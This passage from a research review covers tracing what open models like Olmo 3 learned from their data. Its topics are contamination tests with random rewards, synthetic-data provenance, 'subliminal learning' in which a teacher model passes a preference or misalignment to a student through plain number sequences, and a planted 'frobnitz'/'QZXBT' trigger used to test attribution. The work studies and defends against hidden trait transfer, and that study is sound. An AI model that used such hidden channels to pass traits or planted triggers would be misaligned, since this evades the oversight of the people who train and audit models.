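Unlike any of these researchers, Ettinger and colleagues could compare the problems with everything their own model had trained on. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, they assembled 13,300 mathematics problems and removed any that overlapped with the pretraining data, the mid-training data or the test questions. The model improved considerably on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions when the rewards were correct, but its scores on every test stayed flat or fell when the rewards were random.

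They take this as evidence that they had removed test material from the training data. The contamination theory also predicts this result. However, the experiment had no contaminated model to compare with the clean one, and Shao and colleagues had already found that random rewards did not help OLMo 2. The result may therefore reflect something about Ai2's models other than clean data. For example, Olmo 3 may lack Qwen's habit of reasoning in code.

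The absence of a gain in the random-reward test is also only weak evidence that the data is clean. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), the study of paraphrased questions that Ai2 cites, found reworded test questions throughout Olmo 3's training data, despite the team's filtering. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on such paraphrases raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 percentage points, but did not improve accuracy on a comparison test. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that can match reworded text, lists 36 contaminated test questions that only this kind of search had flagged. Researchers found this contamination, which the random-reward test had not revealed, because they could search the corpus.

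Olmo's data thus settled a question about Olmo, since anyone can check what the filtering removed and what it left behind. But searching Dolma 3 cannot show what Alibaba's Qwen learned from, so Olmo's data did not settle why Qwen improved.

### Gains on problems that could not have leaked

In late 2026, another study of Ai2's models weakened the contamination theory. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to OLMo 2 7B at checkpoints throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

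At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with four of the eight runs reaching between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was unstable across 12 mid-training checkpoints. The average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Olmo 3 7B also showed large gains from random rewards, later in its mid-training.

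Mao and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same stored answers with the same random rewards, to test whether the later checkpoint gained more only because it produced better answers to learn from. The later one still gained more. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but no run exceeded 23% without that instruction.

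A model cannot learn arithmetic from random tokens, so it must have been learning to use an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues suggest that it learned to combine its knowledge, but they admit that it may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably. The second explanation seems likely for at least part of the gain, because if a model can reach 68.5% after training on random tokens, many of its original errors probably came from failing to finish or present its answers properly.

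These results show that random rewards can raise scores without leaked answers, but not that they did so for Qwen on MATH-500. The gains there may have had more than one cause, since clipping could strengthen memorised answers as well as useful habits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training methods, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

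New problems can also resemble ones in the training data. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes many synthetic word problems in primary-school arithmetic. Mao and colleagues' questions could not have appeared there, but the model could have learned the format from these word problems. A researcher could test this by branching from the last pretraining checkpoint and repeating the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training without the word problems. If random rewards then stopped working, the word problems would be a causal source of the effect.

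The same approach could provide the contaminated model that the Olmo 3 control lacked. One branch of mid-training would include the MATH-500 problems with their solutions, and the other would include similar problems not on the test. If random rewards raised MATH-500 scores only in the first branch, leaked problems would be enough to produce the effect in an Olmo model. Outsiders can run this experiment on Olmo, but only Alibaba could run the corresponding test on Qwen, by removing the problems from its corpus and retraining the model.

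## What stays untraceable when all the data is public?

Even if a developer published every document that its model trained on, in the order of training, some of the model's features would be hard to trace. Thousands of documents can contribute to one feature. Other models may have written the documents, and a document may pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. During reinforcement learning, a model also trains on text that it has just written itself, which no corpus contains.

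### Documents written by other models

Ettinger and colleagues label about 57 of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix as synthetic. Models wrote somewhat less than that, because the label also covers 5 billion tokens of Flan, which puts existing test questions into templates. For about 18 billion tokens, the team names both the model and the material it worked from:

| Dataset | Tokens in mix | Written by | Starting material |
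|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit To Flashcards | 5.90B | GPT-4o mini | Reddit posts and comments |
| CraneMath | 5.62B | Qwen3 | Mathematical web pages |
| Wiki To RCQA | 3.0B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Wikipedia passages |
| MegaMatt | 1.73B | Qwen3 | Mathematical web pages |
| OMR Rewrite FullThoughts | 0.85B | GPT-4.1 | Worked mathematics solutions |
| Math and Code Meta-Reasoning | 0.84B | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Mathematics and coding problems |
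| Program-Verifiable | 0.16B | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Problems generated by a program |

Other sets contain reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ (1.87 billion tokens) and Google's Gemini (0.25 billion). Dolci, the post-training data, also includes synthetic examples with long reasoning passages.

Suppose a researcher retrains Olmo 3 without CraneMath and a feature for a certain style of proof disappears. CraneMath is a causal source, but the style could come from the original web pages, the instructions for rewriting them, or Qwen3, the model that rewrote them. She can compare each rewritten page with its original to see what changed. If Qwen3 added the style, she cannot trace it further, because Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training data.

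Llama models rewrote the pages in an earlier dataset, SwallowMath, and their licence restricts how others can use the text. Ettinger and colleagues therefore made CraneMath by giving the same prompt and source collection to Qwen3. Someone could train one small model on each dataset to see which features depend on the rewriting model. A feature that formed only with CraneMath would probably come partly from Qwen3, while one that formed with both would more likely come from the pages or the prompt. The Olmo 3 team compared only scores on a mathematics test, which rose by 18.5 points with CraneMath and 16.0 with SwallowMath.

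Researchers can also download Qwen3 and use it to rewrite the pages again with a different prompt. They have less control over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offers only as a service and can withdraw.

The usual remedy is a provenance label on each synthetic document, giving the model and its version, the prompt, the source text and any later filtering. Ai2 already provides much of this for whole datasets, including the prompts for several of its new ones, but K2 Horizon's Pretrain-Behaviors card doesn't list which subsets a model generated. Nobody can label all the synthetic text in a web crawl. Olmo 3's crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it probably includes many unlabeled machine-written pages.

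The case for labels rests more on argument than on experiments. A label identifies the model that wrote a document, but not the training text that made the model write that way. Researchers could trace the influence back to that text only if the model were fully open. A developer could make this possible by generating its synthetic text with an open model, though the text might be worse.

### A preference passed on through numbers

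In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
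3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. A second copy of the model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In the wolf experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when it was trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in the same way.

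A developer could publish all 10,000 number sequences and a search for "wolf" would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the animal in a model's activations either, when it compared those on 512 sequences from a biased teacher with those on 512 ordinary ones. Ranking training examples by how strongly they activate a direction, as Kowal and colleagues did to find harmful examples, would probably miss these sequences. The gradients contained a signal, but it was too weak to identify the animal for anyone who didn't already know what to look for.

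Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait. The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\mathbf{J}\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

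$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert\mathbf{J}\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, the two copies of $\mathbf{J}$ no longer match, so the product can be negative. But the theorem covers only a single small step, and a student can move closer to its teacher without showing the trait.

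Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in the text to "divergence tokens", the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the training objective largely removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the student learns an internal direction matching the teacher's for every trait tested, including traits that did not show up in the student's answers. Training on unrelated text may therefore change a model's representations even when its behaviour looks the same.

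### Do the models have to be related?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and some later work agrees. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A second copy of the original model, trained on those answers, became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A Nemotron model trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its 9.8% before training.

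*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite. The study varied how the teacher and student were pretrained and found that transfer did not require the two to share initial weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. It used base models instead of chat models, which may account for some of the disagreement. A shared base model seems to make transfer more likely but may not be essential.

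How robust the effect is remains unclear too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights $\mathbf{W}_0$ and learns two thin matrices:

$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{W}_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

LoRA's rank $r$ limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disputes that LoRA is necessary. Transfer also depended on the system prompt the student had seen in training. When the researchers removed it, the share of answers in which one student mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The amount of data needed also limits transfer, since most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples,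 according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

Models from OpenAI and Alibaba generated billions of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens. Neither company's models share a base with Olmo, so if Cloud and colleagues are right, hidden traits are unlikely to have passed from those models to Olmo. The risk is greater for a developer that trains each new model on text from an earlier version built on the same base.

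### Searching by gradient instead of meaning

Influence functions don't depend on what a document means, so in principle they can find a source even when its text shows no connection to the feature. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and three animals for each model.

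They ranked the data by its estimated influence on the preference, divided the ranking into tenths, and trained a separate student on each tenth. If $R$ is how often a student names the target animal, the quality of a ranking is

$$Q = \frac{R_{\text{top tenth}} - R_{\text{bottom tenth}}}{R_{\text{all data}} - R_{\text{no training}}}$$

A score of 0 means the ranking is useless, and a score of 1 means the top and bottom tenths differ as much as training on all the data differs from not training at all.

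The best gradient method was EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for large models. When it ranked individual tokens, $Q$ was between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. For Qwen2.5-3B's preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset.

Ranking whole sequences, which is closer to tracing a document, was much less reliable than ranking tokens. It worked well for Qwen with dogs but less well for Qwen with elephants. On Olmo 3, every method scored about zero for two of the three animals. The signal may be in a few tokens scattered across many sequences, so averaging over a sequence would hide it. Divergence tokens generally gave a better token ranking than EK-FAC, but finding them requires other teacher models with different preferences, which an outside investigator would rarely have.

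These methods also need to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid this by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset separately and records the change in weights, $\Delta_j$. It assumes that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills in each dataset vary. The estimated direction of the trait is

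$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} \propto \mathbf{S}^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $\mathbf{S}$ describes how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now dominates.

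Moving the model far along this direction makes it bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, so a researcher can identify it. STIFLE recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without being given the animal as input, and removing the direction had almost no effect on other tasks. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also identifies only the trait a teacher passed on, not the documents that carried it. Provenance labels would help, because a researcher has to know which datasets came from the same teacher.

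### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Dolci includes the prompts for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but the model learned from its own answers to them. Those answers depended on what it had already learned. Someone who wanted to trace a behaviour to this stage would need a record of each attempt:

- the prompt and the full text of the answer
- the reward, and the advantage that training calculated from it
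- the version of the model that wrote the answer, and the probability it gave each token
- the training step that used the answer

The method in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* already assembles most of this during training. Each record contains the prompt, answer and reward and, for each token, estimates of the expected reward and the advantage.

Saving the text of a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Saving the model after every training step would take more space. A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 steps would take 14 terabytes. A developer could instead save every hundredth version and recompute the others from the recorded answers, if its software gives exactly the same result each time.

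Even a perfect record of training can't always show what a single answer caused. Suppose a model happens to check its working in one early answer and is rewarded. It then checks more often and is rewarded again, until checking becomes a habit. A researcher could delete the early answer and repeat the training on all the later ones. The habit would probably still form because many of the later answers include checking, even though the model might never have written those answers without the early one.

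*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes between these two experiments, replaying the saved data and letting the changed model collect new data. It proves that replay cannot in general determine the result of collecting new data, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. Saved data is enough to calculate that result in a simpler setting, where the model affects future data only through choices with known probabilities and the original run had some chance of making every choice the changed model would make. A language model that solves problems with an automatic checker meets some of these conditions, but over thousands of steps the changed model may write answers that the original almost never would.

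### Tests on individual attempts

An early framework, *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), scored attempts only by their effect on the current round of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow an attempt through later rounds. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights caused by removing the attempt, each later step updates it roughly as

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{A}\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + \mathbf{B}\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

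The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ covers the effect of later training on the same data, and $\mathbf{B}$ covers the change in the data that the model collects.

They tested the scores on two simulated walking robots by removing groups of attempts and retraining with newly collected data. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the older method TracIn. Leaving out $\mathbf{B}$ made almost no difference. That seems to make Rege's problem less serious, but the test covered only two rounds, and a habit like checking one's work could develop over hundreds of rounds. Filtering attempts with a version without $\mathbf{B}$ also improved the results when they trained a language model to be less toxic, though this doesn't show that the method had found the attempts behind a particular behaviour.

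The scores in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* also contain useful information, but the study did not check them against a known cause. The method scores each answer by comparing its gradient with the gradient on a set of good solutions, and discards the answer if its gradient points away from theirs. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems from 40.3% to 46.1%. Correct answers with bad reasoning were also more common among those it discarded.

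In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A short warm-up taught the model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then gave a large bonus to some of the early answers that contained "QZXBT". These rewarded answers were a known cause of the behaviour because, in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made it 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

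Gradient methods found the steps at which the model was learning, but not the answers that taught it the behaviour. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without looking for any particular behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. Under GRPO, the training algorithm, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward within groups, which made the gradients larger.

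Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. After controlling for each answer's probability under the model, the AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second run's checkpoint, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The most promising result came from looking only at the "QZXBT" tokens, whose gradients pointed in the direction of the behaviour in all three runs. Picking out the relevant tokens is easier for an invented word than for a behaviour like flattery, which can run through a whole answer.

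Nautiyal could not score the answers the model had trained on, because the training logs contained only hashes, short codes that can confirm a text but not reproduce it. Nautiyal instead scored new answers from a saved checkpoint, so it is unknown whether the original answers would have given a clearer result.
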